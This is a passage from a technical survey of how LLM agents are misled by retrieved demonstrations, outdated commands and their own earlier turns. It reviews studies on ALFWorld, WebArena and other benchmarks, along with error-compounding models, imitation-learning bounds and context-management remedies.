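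The routines can come from human recordings or from the agent's own runs. When they come from the agent's runs, another language model judges whether each run succeeded, and only apparent successes become routines. Wang and colleagues used this second version on WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website. GPT-4 completed 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that used no human-written knowledge of the sites. That earlier agent also received the page's code. With only the simplified page outline that Wang and colleagues used, it scored 15.0%, so the gain with the same page input was 20.5 points.

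Many WebArena tasks are near-repeats made from the same template. On a subset with one task per template, the routines raised the success rate from 20.5% to 33.2%, so they also help with new kinds of tasks.

The placeholders themselves seem to have contributed little. For comparison, Wang and colleagues kept whole trajectories with their specific values and removed only invalid steps and runs with duplicate action sequences.

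| Material in the prompt | WebArena, tasks completed (%) | Mind2Web, steps correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the agent's past runs (WebArena) or MindAct (Mind2Web) | 15.0 | 36.2 |
| Whole trajectories with specific values | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| Short routines with placeholders | 35.5 | 45.1 |

On WebArena, replacing specific values with placeholders and shortening the trajectories did not change the success rate, although the agent needed slightly fewer steps (5.9 instead of 6.3). On Mind2Web, these changes account for 1.7 points of an 8.9-point gain. Wang and colleagues argue that concrete examples bias an agent toward page elements like the ones in the example. This may happen, but the changes raised the share of correctly chosen elements by only 1.1 points. If the specific values were spurious cues, they rarely changed the outcome.

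Even a routine with no specific values can mislead an agent. On Mind2Web, agents with routines chose the right element more often than MindAct did, but scored slightly lower on choosing what to do with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents sometimes followed a routine when the current page required something else.

### When a missing detail matters

Cutting a detail from a demonstration can remove a spurious cue, but it can also remove information the agent needs. This is safest when the agent can find the current value elsewhere. A product name is in the user's request and the search box's number is on the current page, so replacing either with a placeholder loses little information. In AppWorld, the agent can look up a new access token, but it still needs the function names.

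It is harder for an agent to work out how a page behaves. Murty and colleagues mention date fields, which may accept typed text or require the user to click through a calendar. A routine with only the step "enter {date}" removes the misleading December, but it also leaves out how to use the calendar. A better routine would include the calendar clicks without specifying the month.

Adding more page detail does not always help, however. When Wang and colleagues added filtered page code to their short page descriptions, GPT-3.5's step success rate fell from 34.6% to 32.9%. The added code lacked the correct element 47% of the time, so it often made the prompt longer without supplying what the agent needed.

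The agent must also be able to depart from a routine when the page changes. In another test, Wang and colleagues turned each routine into a single command that carries out all its steps. This fails on some flight-booking sites, where entering "New York" brings up a list of nearby airports. The command cannot choose one because its actions were all fixed before the list appeared. An agent that reads the same routine as text and acts one step at a time can at least see the list before choosing.

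## Outdated commands in retrieved trajectories

A trajectory can accurately record a successful run but contain commands that no longer work because the interface has since changed. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrieved successful ALFWorld trajectories in an older command format for agents that had to use the current one. These agents did much worse than agents without retrieved trajectories, and rewriting about 2% of the lines removed the harm.

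### The old command and the new one

In the demonstrations by Yao and colleagues, the agent places a lettuce on a table with the command "put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1". Rozanov and Rei (2024) report in *StateAct* that the December 2024 release of ALFWorld replaced "put" with "move". A more recent prompt, printed in *Cortex* (2026), lists the new form.

Li and colleagues don't print their list of rewrites, but it probably included this change:

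| Old format | Current format |
|---|---|
| put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1 | move lettuce 1 to diningtable 1 |

Every ALFWorld task except the 18 lamp tasks ends with placing an object. An agent that copies the old command can therefore find the lettuce, wash it and carry it to the table, but still fail at the last step.

### What ten old trajectories did

The store contained 252 successful trajectories from training tasks. For each of the 134 test tasks, a search program retrieved the ten most similar trajectories. Li and colleagues reused these lists, so the main comparisons differ in how the prompt presents the trajectories, not in which ones the program retrieved. Every prompt, including the one without retrieved trajectories, also contained the same human-written example. The agents ran at temperature zero and could take up to 30 steps.

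The store and the retrieval method came from *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which also used a language model to summarise trajectories as short, abstract instructions called scripts. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model.

| Retrieved material in the prompt | 14B model (%) | 72B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Ten full trajectories | 20.1 | 69.4 |
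| Scripts | 74.6 | 90.3 |
| Scripts and full trajectories | 20.9 | 62.7 |

The smaller model went from 97 completed tasks to 27. If the old command had ruined every placing task, only the 18 lamp tasks could have succeeded, so the result is not far from the worst case. The larger model must have found the right command more often. Scripts did harm only when the trajectories were added to them. ExpeL, which retrieves whole trajectories along with general lessons, also did badly, at 15.7% and 66.4%.

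In the original study by Fang and colleagues, full trajectories raised the 72B model's success rate on test tasks from 41.3% to 69.6%, almost the same score it reached with trajectories in the later study. The two studies differ mainly in the agent's success rate without trajectories, which was 41.3% in the original study and 87.3% in the later one. The human-written example in every prompt may account for part of this gap. An agent that already knows the current commands benefits less from old trajectories and can be harmed more by them.

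Full trajectories also harmed a non-Qwen model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, whose success rate dropped from 78.4% to 59.7%. The model attempted the same tasks in both conditions, and the trajectories turned 38 successes into failures and 13 failures into successes. If the trajectories had no effect, these 51 changes should have split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0006. However, Li and colleagues report no run of this model with rewritten commands, so the outdated format is a likely but unproven cause of its losses.

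### Separating length from content

Ten full trajectories add about 15,000 tokens to the prompt, so the agents might have failed because of the amount of text rather than the old commands. Li and colleagues varied the two separately.

| Version of the trajectories | Average tokens | 14B model (%) | 72B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full length | 15,401 | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| Original, cut short | 2,004 | 23.1 | 80.6 |
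| Commands rewritten, full length | 15,342 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Commands rewritten, cut short | about 1,500 | 70.9 | 83.6 |
| Bare action sequences | 290 | 79.1 | 91.8 |
| MATE | 1,617 | 81.3 | 93.3 |

In the full-length version, rewriting 19 of 877 lines changed the average length by only 59 tokens, but the smaller model completed 83 more tasks and the larger one 25 more. With the commands corrected, 15,000 tokens of old trajectories caused no net harm to either model.

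Cutting the original trajectories short recovered only 3.0 points for the smaller model, but 11.2 of the 17.9 points lost for the larger one. The larger model's recovery may not be due to length alone, because the cut also removed most of the outdated commands. A full trajectory averages about 1,500 tokens, so the shortened prompt had room for one full trajectory and part of a second. Placing usually comes at the end of a run, so the agent may have read only one outdated placing command, where it had previously read ten or more.

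The shortened version with rewritten commands did slightly worse than using no retrieved trajectories. It usually had room for only one trajectory, so the full-length version may help because it includes several.

The researchers' own method, MATE, selects trajectories. The bare action sequences keep the commands from these trajectories but leave out the observations, and they worked about as well as MATE. With the smaller model, MATE solved 15 tasks that the action sequences did not, the action sequences solved 12 that MATE did not, and the other 107 had the same outcome with both. With the larger model, the numbers were 5, 3 and 126. For household tasks, most of the useful information in a trajectory seems to fit into a short list of valid commands.

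### How MATE adapts a trajectory

MATE, short for Memory Adaptation for Task-Conditioned Execution, is a program that edits trajectories after retrieval and before the agent reads them. It follows fixed rules and makes no extra calls to a language model. It has five steps:

1. Delete the instruction that opened the old run, along with any acknowledgement that follows it.
2. Pair each action with the environment's messages just before and after it, cut each message to 320 characters, and drop the agent's thoughts.
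3. Look up each action in a fixed list of old and new forms. Replace exact matches and leave all other actions unchanged.
4. Write the result as records of condition, action and effect. For planning tasks, write a list of constraints instead. The researchers chose the format for each benchmark in advance.
5. Start with an instruction about the current interface, then add records in order of retrieval until the token budget is full.

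A hypothetical record for the lettuce could have the condition "On the diningtable 1, you see a plate 1", the action "move lettuce 1 to diningtable 1" and the effect "You put the lettuce 1 in/on the diningtable 1". The effect would keep the old wording because the third step changes only actions.

Li and colleagues tested the 14B model with individual processing steps removed. Without the rewriting, success dropped from 81.3% to 51.5%. That is still more than twice the 23.1% with truncated original trajectories, so the other steps apparently helped, plausibly by deleting the old instruction and adding a current one. With the old instruction kept, success was 73.1%, but the difference of 11 tasks could be due to chance. Removing the token budget made the material almost five times as long but left success at 81.3%, so the budget saved computation without improving accuracy.

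Most of MATE's gain over raw trajectories comes from removing the harm those trajectories cause. Compared with no retrieved material, MATE added 9.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one. Only the 6.0-point gain was statistically significant.

### When full trajectories work better

Full trajectories helped when their commands were valid. With full, newly collected ALFWorld trajectories, the 14B model completed 79.9% of tasks, compared with 76.9% using MATE and 72.4% with no retrieved material. On ScienceWorld, where the stored trajectories came from the same agent, the corresponding scores were 38.3%, 36.9% and 25.5%. The trajectories in these tests contained nothing important for MATE to repair, and its editing brought no benefit.

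On TravelPlanner, MATE did clearly worse than full trajectories. A trip plan passes this benchmark only if it meets a budget and all other requirements. When the 72B model received the material for both planning and execution, 11.3% of its plans passed with full trajectories, 6.4% with MATE and 0.3% with neither. Here, MATE discards the details of earlier trips and keeps a checklist of transport, accommodation, meals, attractions and total cost. A full trajectory also shows how one choice constrains the next. The researchers therefore recommend adapting trajectories selectively and keeping the originals.

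### Interface mismatch or spurious cue

The outdated command reflects an interface mismatch rather than a spurious correlation in the usual sense. "Put" worked in every room until the developers changed the game, whereas a search that begins at cabinet 1 may have succeeded only because of how one room was arranged. Comparing several old trajectories would not expose the mismatch, since they all use the same wording.

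The old wording still acts as a spurious cue under the test of editing one detail, because the agents' results differed greatly between the original and rewritten trajectories even though the correct placing command was the same with both. The agents evidently had another way to know the current command, since they completed 72.4% and 87.3% of tasks without any retrieved trajectories. Even with MATE's instruction about the current interface, the smaller model completed 28 fewer tasks with unrewritten trajectories than with none.

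The baseline also makes it possible to test whether the retrieved demonstrations were worse than none, which the experiments by Verma and colleagues could not do because they had no condition without demonstrations. Here the net harm, s_none − s_mis, was 52.3 points for the smaller model and 17.9 for the larger one. Missing help cannot explain these losses, because the agents did better with no retrieved help. Together with the full-length control, this makes the study the clearest evidence among the household experiments that a few words specific to old demonstrations can affect an agent's actions. This evidence is indirect because the researchers report success rates and not the commands that the agents typed.

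Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, measured the copied wording directly. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting by listing the participants under "attendees". The service then renames this field "guests", and the agent must schedule another meeting. The tool definition in the agent's prompt lists "guests", but if the agent still uses "attendees", the service returns no error and stores a meeting with no participants.

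Across six models, 69% of first calls still used the old form when the tool definition showed the change, and 99% did when only separate documentation described it. When the definition showed the new form, agents with outdated experience completed 49% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents with valid experience. Storing the experience as notes reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. The experience was the agent's own earlier task in the same conversation, which may influence it more strongly than a retrieved trajectory would.

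Warnings worked only in some positions. An instruction in the system prompt to check the documentation lowered success from 46% to 29%, while the same instruction at the end of the request raised it to 99%. It did almost nothing when the documentation lacked the answer. Having the agent read back and correct the stored result raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation, but required more than twice as many model calls. MATE places its instruction about the current interface before the old trajectories, and Li and colleagues did not test whether moving it next to the task would work better.

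Another remedy is to translate commands after the agent writes them. Rozanov and Rei did this for the older ALFWorld format by converting "put … in …" and "put … on …", which the game rejected, to the required "in/on" form. The same approach could convert "put" to "move" without editing the stored trajectories. It would fail for some of the changes that Xu and colleagues tested, such as a priority scale where 1 changes from highest to lowest. The old command is still valid there but has the opposite meaning, so the command alone doesn't show whether it needs translating. Rewriting stored trajectories has the same problem unless the store records which version each one came from.

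However, outdated experience doesn't always mislead. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small Qwen model a shopping routine that picks the cheapest item in each category and adds up the prices. In one task, the routine gave a total of $8, but a discount on another pair lowered the best total to $7. The model chose the $7 pair with and without the routine. In 32 responses to tasks with four kinds of mismatch, the model never made the error that following the old routine would cause. The sample is small, and the tasks were much easier to check than a command format, since the prompt contained all the prices and discounts and the model made only one decision.

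## How one misled step affects the rest of a long task

Cao's shopping test required only one decision. An ALFWorld task can require 50, and each wrong one can change what the agent sees next. The simplest model of such a task assumes that the agent makes an error with the same probability e at every step, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing T steps is then

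(1 − e)^T.

If the agent has a probability e = 0.02 of failing at each step, it completes 90% of 5-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks. A small increase in e hurts longer tasks much more. If a misleading demonstration raises e to 0.03, success falls from 90% to 86% over 5 steps but from 36% to 22% over 50. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the success formula, (1 − e)^n, for the task length n at which an agent succeeds half the time. The result is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or about 34 steps at e = 0.02 and 69 at e = 0.01.

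Success rates often fall roughly like this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compares three curve shapes, and a constant-factor drop per step fitted best for 28 of 36 model and task combinations. In the others, success dropped more suddenly at a certain length. A good fit doesn't confirm the assumptions, though. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change but an agent that is on track still has an error rate of 2% per step, averaged across tasks.

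| Assumption | On track after 5 steps (%) | On track after 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 90 | 36 |
| 10% chance of recovery at each step | 92 | 83 |
| The same, but one error in four is permanent | 92 | 69 |
| All errors come from one cue in 10% of tasks, no recovery | 93 | 90 |

After 5 steps, the four versions are almost indistinguishable, so short tests can't show which one describes an agent.

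### Recovery

An agent that goes to the wrong cabinet can usually go to another one. To allow for this, suppose the agent is either on track or off track. At each step it leaves the track with probability e, or returns to it with probability r. In the long run the two movements balance, so if p is the share of time on track, then p · e = (1 − p) · r, which gives

p = r / (r + e).

With r = 0.10 and e = 0.02, p is 83%. p only approximates the success rate, because each detour lasts 1/r = 10 steps on average and the agent may reach its step limit before it recovers. Some errors are permanent, such as sending an email to the wrong person. If one error in four is permanent, the share on track keeps falling and reaches 36% at step 200.

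Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured recovery in recorded runs of agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in the desktop benchmark and 32.8% in the web benchmark. The corrected errors took a median of two steps to fix in the desktop benchmark and three in the web benchmark. If the chance of recovery at each step, r, were constant, a median of two steps would mean that agents corrected 99.9% of errors within 20 steps, yet 45.2% of the desktop errors remained uncorrected. Some runs may have ended too soon, but more likely agents correct some errors easily and others almost never.

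Recovery also depends on the model. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B corrected only 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks.

An agent may fail to recover even when it has the necessary information. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first relevant error came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. These figures exclude runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and went on to succeed.

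If a demonstration caused the error, the agent may also make it again after recovering.

### Shared causes

Errors can also be correlated. Suppose that one cue misleads the agent in 10% of tasks, where it causes an error at 20% of steps, and that the agent makes no other errors. The average error rate is still 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% per step. But the success rate over T steps is now 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80^T, or about 90% for T = 50, because the errors all occur in the same 10% of tasks.

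Errors caused by spurious cues are probably more like this than like random slips. A habit of searching cabinets first does no harm when the object is in one. The outdated "put" command is an extreme case because it affects every task except those with a lamp.

Retrying is much less useful when errors have a shared cause. With independent errors, three attempts raise the chance of completing a 50-step task at least once from 36% to 74%. With the shared cue, the chance stays at 90% however often the agent tries, because the same tasks fail every time. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in problems made from templates, where failures clustered on a few values. Sampling more answers filtered out random errors but not systematic ones.

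Repeated runs can at least reveal that a shared cause exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran agents several times on each of its tasks. If the runs were independent, all runs of a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the actual figure was 83%, according to an analysis cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). The cause could be that some tasks are harder than others. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) treats failure in every run of a task as a sign that the agent lacks the ability. A spurious cue can also make every run fail, so telling the two apart requires repeating the runs with a different demonstration.

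The relationship between task length and success is less informative. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a roughly constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, and that they are therefore poor at recovering from mistakes. Ord later concluded that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

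Zhao also found that the error rate per step can depend on the number of steps in the task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

### The imitation-learning bound

Concern about compounding errors comes from imitation learning and predates language-model agents. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. A skilled expert makes few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after one. When the trained policy makes a mistake, it may reach a situation unlike any in its training data and make further mistakes there.

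Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the task length. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in situations that the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

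*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term using a policy that never recovers from an error. In a task of T steps, the policy makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps, including step t. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the loss is about εT²/2 steps when εT is small. With ε = 0.02, the policy loses an average of 0.29 steps in a 5-step task and 18.8 in a 50-step task, about 65 times as many in a task ten times as long.

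The bound describes the worst case. At T = 50 and ε = 0.02, it allows an extra cost of 50, the same as failing at every step.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, adds the missing examples to the training data. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, first train a policy on the expert's trajectories. They then run that policy, record the situations it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. These answers join the old data, a new policy learns from the combined set, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

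J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the situations from all N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, the main term at T = 50 and an error of 0.02 is 3 instead of 50. If the expert can't recover from the wrong action, u grows with T and the guarantee is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in every environment, even if it can query the expert.

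### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because it has learned to rely on the wrong input. Suppose a car learns to brake from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the policy may learn to brake only when the light is on. The car then fails to brake on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give this example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They found the same problem in simulated control tasks and video games when they added the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, this made the policy better at predicting the expert's actions but worse at playing.

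They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far (144.92 against 268.95) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied a lot between tests, so the difference in distance is more convincing.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of the problem, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is causal confusion or the change in situations after training. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the problem remains unsolved because asking the expert takes a lot of resources, and each less demanding fix works only in a particular case.

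de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks this nearly eliminated the problem within tens of attempts. Like the comparison of D with D′, this approach tests an input by changing it.

### What carries over to a prompted model

The T²ε bound doesn't apply directly to an agent that reads demonstrations in its prompt, because the agent hasn't trained on them and can use what it learned elsewhere to handle situations they don't show. GPT-4 did this with the shortest-route demonstrations of Verma and colleagues.

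The feedback between actions and observations does carry over. An agent's accuracy on the steps of someone else's successful run may overstate how well it would do alone, because its mistakes don't affect the later steps. Mind2Web's step success rates have this weakness, since the agent chooses each action on a page that a human reached.

A prompt can also include a small version of DAgger's extra data, such as the failed commands that Verma and colleagues added to some demonstrations. But a prompt has room for only a few such examples, and the errors that researchers choose to show may not be the ones the agent makes.

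Causal confusion also carries over from trained policies to prompted agents, though it is easier to fix there because someone can edit the prompt without retraining the model. A demonstration may move from cabinet 1 to cabinet 2 because the object wasn't in cabinet 1, but the agent may infer that cabinet 2 always comes next. Both rules fit the demonstration, but the second fails when the object is in cabinet 1.

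### Past errors in the prompt

An error can make later errors more likely because its text stays in the model's context. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so an old mistake doesn't automatically count again.

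All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, still made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, so the rate must have risen after the first turn.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone lowered it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, including the mistakes, much as it continues the pattern of demonstrations.

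Larger models handled long tasks better but were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. Reasoning before answering made a big difference in models trained to do it. Qwen3's reasoning versions kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because they were trained with reinforcement learning, or because the prompt omits their earlier reasoning, so they work out each turn afresh. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

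This protection may not extend to every cue, since the reasoning models that Chua and Evans tested still sometimes followed the black squares.

Showing the model only its most recent turns also helped, but this works only if the agent does not need the older ones, such as when it needs just the last sum. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in the prompt and introduced new errors.

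Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from realistic benchmarks and estimated that 48% of those in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it. If self-conditioning does occur and raises e from 2% to 4% after the first error, the long-run share of time on track in the recovery model falls from 83% to 71%.

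### Follow-up experiments in 2026

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at reasoning problems into the prompts of 11 models. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new errors had a similar structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful self-check fully removed the effect.

An error can also persist without causing any new ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, keep a count of records over 400 steps. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But after Serval added 10 to one of its earlier counts, it continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Repeating the true count before each new message corrected all 20 within two steps. Such failures aren't inevitable. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried exact values through 196 dependent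 tool calls.

The most direct evidence for agents comes from ALFWorld. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused unfinished runs of Qwen3-8B and inserted one to three failed commands with their error messages, without changing the room or the number of remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of equal length.

| Inserted turns | Points lost, failed commands | Points lost, neutral text |
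|---|---|---|
| One | 4.3 to 4.7 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Two | 5.7 to 6.0 | 3.0 to 3.8 |
| Three | 8.2 to 8.8 | 5.6 to 5.9 |

The content of failures inserted a quarter or half of the way through a run lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points, beyond the effect of length. The gap in ordinary runs was much larger, with 40.1% success without failed commands and at most 16.7% with them. Most of that gap therefore probably reflects harder tasks and wasted actions. Deleting one real failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

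Deleting or rewriting an error in an agent's history is riskier when the mistaken action changed the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid. When a note pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, 66% of the next few entries ended up correct, compared with 51% with a neutral note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%, although the correct value was visible in both cases. The failed commands in ALFWorld had changed nothing, so an agent could safely forget them. But an agent that has left the soapbottle on the toilet by mistake needs to know where it is to move it.

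## An agent's own earlier turns as demonstrations

An agent's earlier turns can mislead it even when none of them contains a mistake. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, gives an example from Manus, a commercial agent whose tasks take about 50 tool calls on average. When Manus helps a user review a batch of 20 resumes, it often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. It may then drift from the task, overgeneralise or make things up.

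The developers' remedy is to make the history less uniform by recording actions and observations with different templates and phrasings, and by making small changes to the order and layout. Ji gives no measurements of the problem or the remedy. Ji also advises developers never to alter earlier turns, because providers charge less for text that the model has already processed ($0.30 instead of $3 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet). To follow both pieces of advice, developers have to add the variation when they first record a turn.

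An agent's history within a run has almost the same form as a set of demonstrations, with observations as the inputs and actions as the outputs. Someone has usually checked the outputs in a demonstration, but not the actions in a history. The names and places in a history belong to the current task, unlike those in a demonstration, so the risk is that the agent will copy a pattern in its earlier choices, such as always trying the next cabinet.

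### Conversational inertia and diagonal attention

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao et al., 2026) calls a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier responses conversational inertia. When a transformer writes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far, and tokens with more weight contribute more information. The paper's first evidence is a pattern of diagonal stripes in plots of these weights. When the model wrote the i-th token of a new response, it gave extra weight to tokens near the i-th position of earlier responses, as one would expect if induction heads were copying them.

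To measure this diagonal attention, they take the weights from the model's final layer, average them over all heads and compute

D = (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_k Σ_{|j−i| ≤ 5} w(i, k, j).

Here n is the number of tokens in the new response, and w(i, k, j) is the weight that its i-th token gives to the j-th token of the k-th earlier response. For the 20th token, only tokens 15 to 25 of each earlier response count.

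Across eight environments, D averaged 0.0205 for Qwen3-8B, or about 2% of all attention and 23% of the attention to earlier responses. D was lower for Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.0154, and Llama also repeated its last action less often. In the crafting game TextCraft, Llama did so 6% of the time and Qwen 28%. In a maze, where repeating a move can be correct, the rates were 17% and 22%.

As the history grew, attention to earlier responses rose while attention to observations stayed about the same. The larger number of responses can explain only part of this rise, because the number of observations grew too.

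### Full history, sliding window and periodic clearing

Wan and colleagues compared several ways of managing the history. Their sliding window keeps only the latest six turns. Periodic clearing, which they call Clip Context, lets the history grow to 11 turns, cuts it back to the latest one and repeats. Both methods show the model six earlier turns on average. In a variant of clearing, a model of the same size summarises the history before each cut.

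The environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, TextCraft and five games or puzzles: the maze, FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes), Hangman, 2048 and Rush Hour. The table gives average scores out of 100, which include partial credit in some environments. "Full history" was limited in several environments. In ALFWorld, for example, it covered only the latest 50 turns, though a run could last 120 steps.

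| Model | Full history | Sliding window | Periodic clearing | Clearing with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

Qwen3-8B scored 62.2 even when its history was always limited to one turn, well above its score with the full history. Clearing the history worked better when fewer turns were left after each cut, with scores of 68.9 for one turn, 67.1 for three and 62.1 for six.

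However, the advantage of clearing over the window varied by task. The maze and TextCraft account for about 60% of Qwen's gain, and TextCraft alone accounts for about 65% of GPT-4o-mini's. On ALFWorld, Qwen scored about the same with clearing (67.7) as with the window (68.2).

### Training on pairs from long and short histories

Context Preference Learning trains a model to resist inertia without information about which actions succeed. At each step of a run, the model proposes one action after reading the full history and another after reading only the latest six turns. The program carries out the full-history action, so inertia still affects the run. It saves a pair of actions only if they differ and the full history is at least 20 steps longer than the shortened one.

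Wan and colleagues then train the model to prefer the short-history action, using direct preference optimisation. This method minimises

−log σ( β · [ log (π(a_short|C) / π_0(a_short|C)) − log (π(a_long|C) / π_0(a_long|C)) ] ).

C is the short history, π_0 is the original model and π is the model in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as π raises the probability of a_short relative to a_long, compared with π_0. As in DAgger, the training situations come from the agent's own runs, but the preferred action comes from the same model given less history, not from an expert.

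With 1,000 pairs from each environment, Qwen3-8B's score under periodic clearing rose from 68.9 to 72.5. Its score with the full history rose from 54.4 to 59.0, and diagonal attention fell by more than 10%. The maze and WebShop account for about two-thirds of the gain under clearing. Llama's score rose only from 59.2 to 59.8, which could be chance. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker inertia.

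The method assumes that the short-history action is usually better. This was true on average for Qwen, but the program never checks whether it holds for each pair. The researchers also trained and tested the model in the same eight environments, so part of the gain may come from practice there. Training on the same pairs with the preferred action picked at random would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of preferring short-history actions.

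### Is imitation the cause?

Diagonal attention may accompany poor decisions without causing them. To track what it has already tried, a model also has to attend to its earlier actions, which are always in about the same place in short responses with a fixed format. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation, but point out that training reduced diagonal attention by 10% more than attention to earlier responses as a whole, which makes a general shift away from the history less likely. A direct test would block diagonal attention during a run and measure the score.

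Their maze experiment is stronger evidence because the agents started from the same cell with the same goal and differed only in the record of their previous four moves. One record showed a direct route (left, left, up, up) and the other a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). Agents with the loop in their history did worse under every method. They scored 3.1 with a sliding window and 32.8 with periodic clearing.

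The window drops the planted moves after a few steps, so they can't have misled the agent directly for the rest of its 60 steps. More likely, the agent continued the loop and its own new moves kept the pattern in the window. Six turns can hold three rounds of "right, left", but the one turn that remains after clearing can't show a loop. The comparison between the two records is less clear, because the direct route also gives the agent more information about where the walls are.

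Outside such a controlled test, clearing the context does more than remove earlier turns the agent could imitate. It also removes failed commands and outdated observations and shortens the context, and any of these changes could explain the higher scores. Summaries added nothing to Qwen's average, and Wan and colleagues conclude that reduced inertia accounts for much of the benefit of summaries in other systems. But the result shows only that clearing matters more than the summary text, and the reason clearing helps remains unclear.

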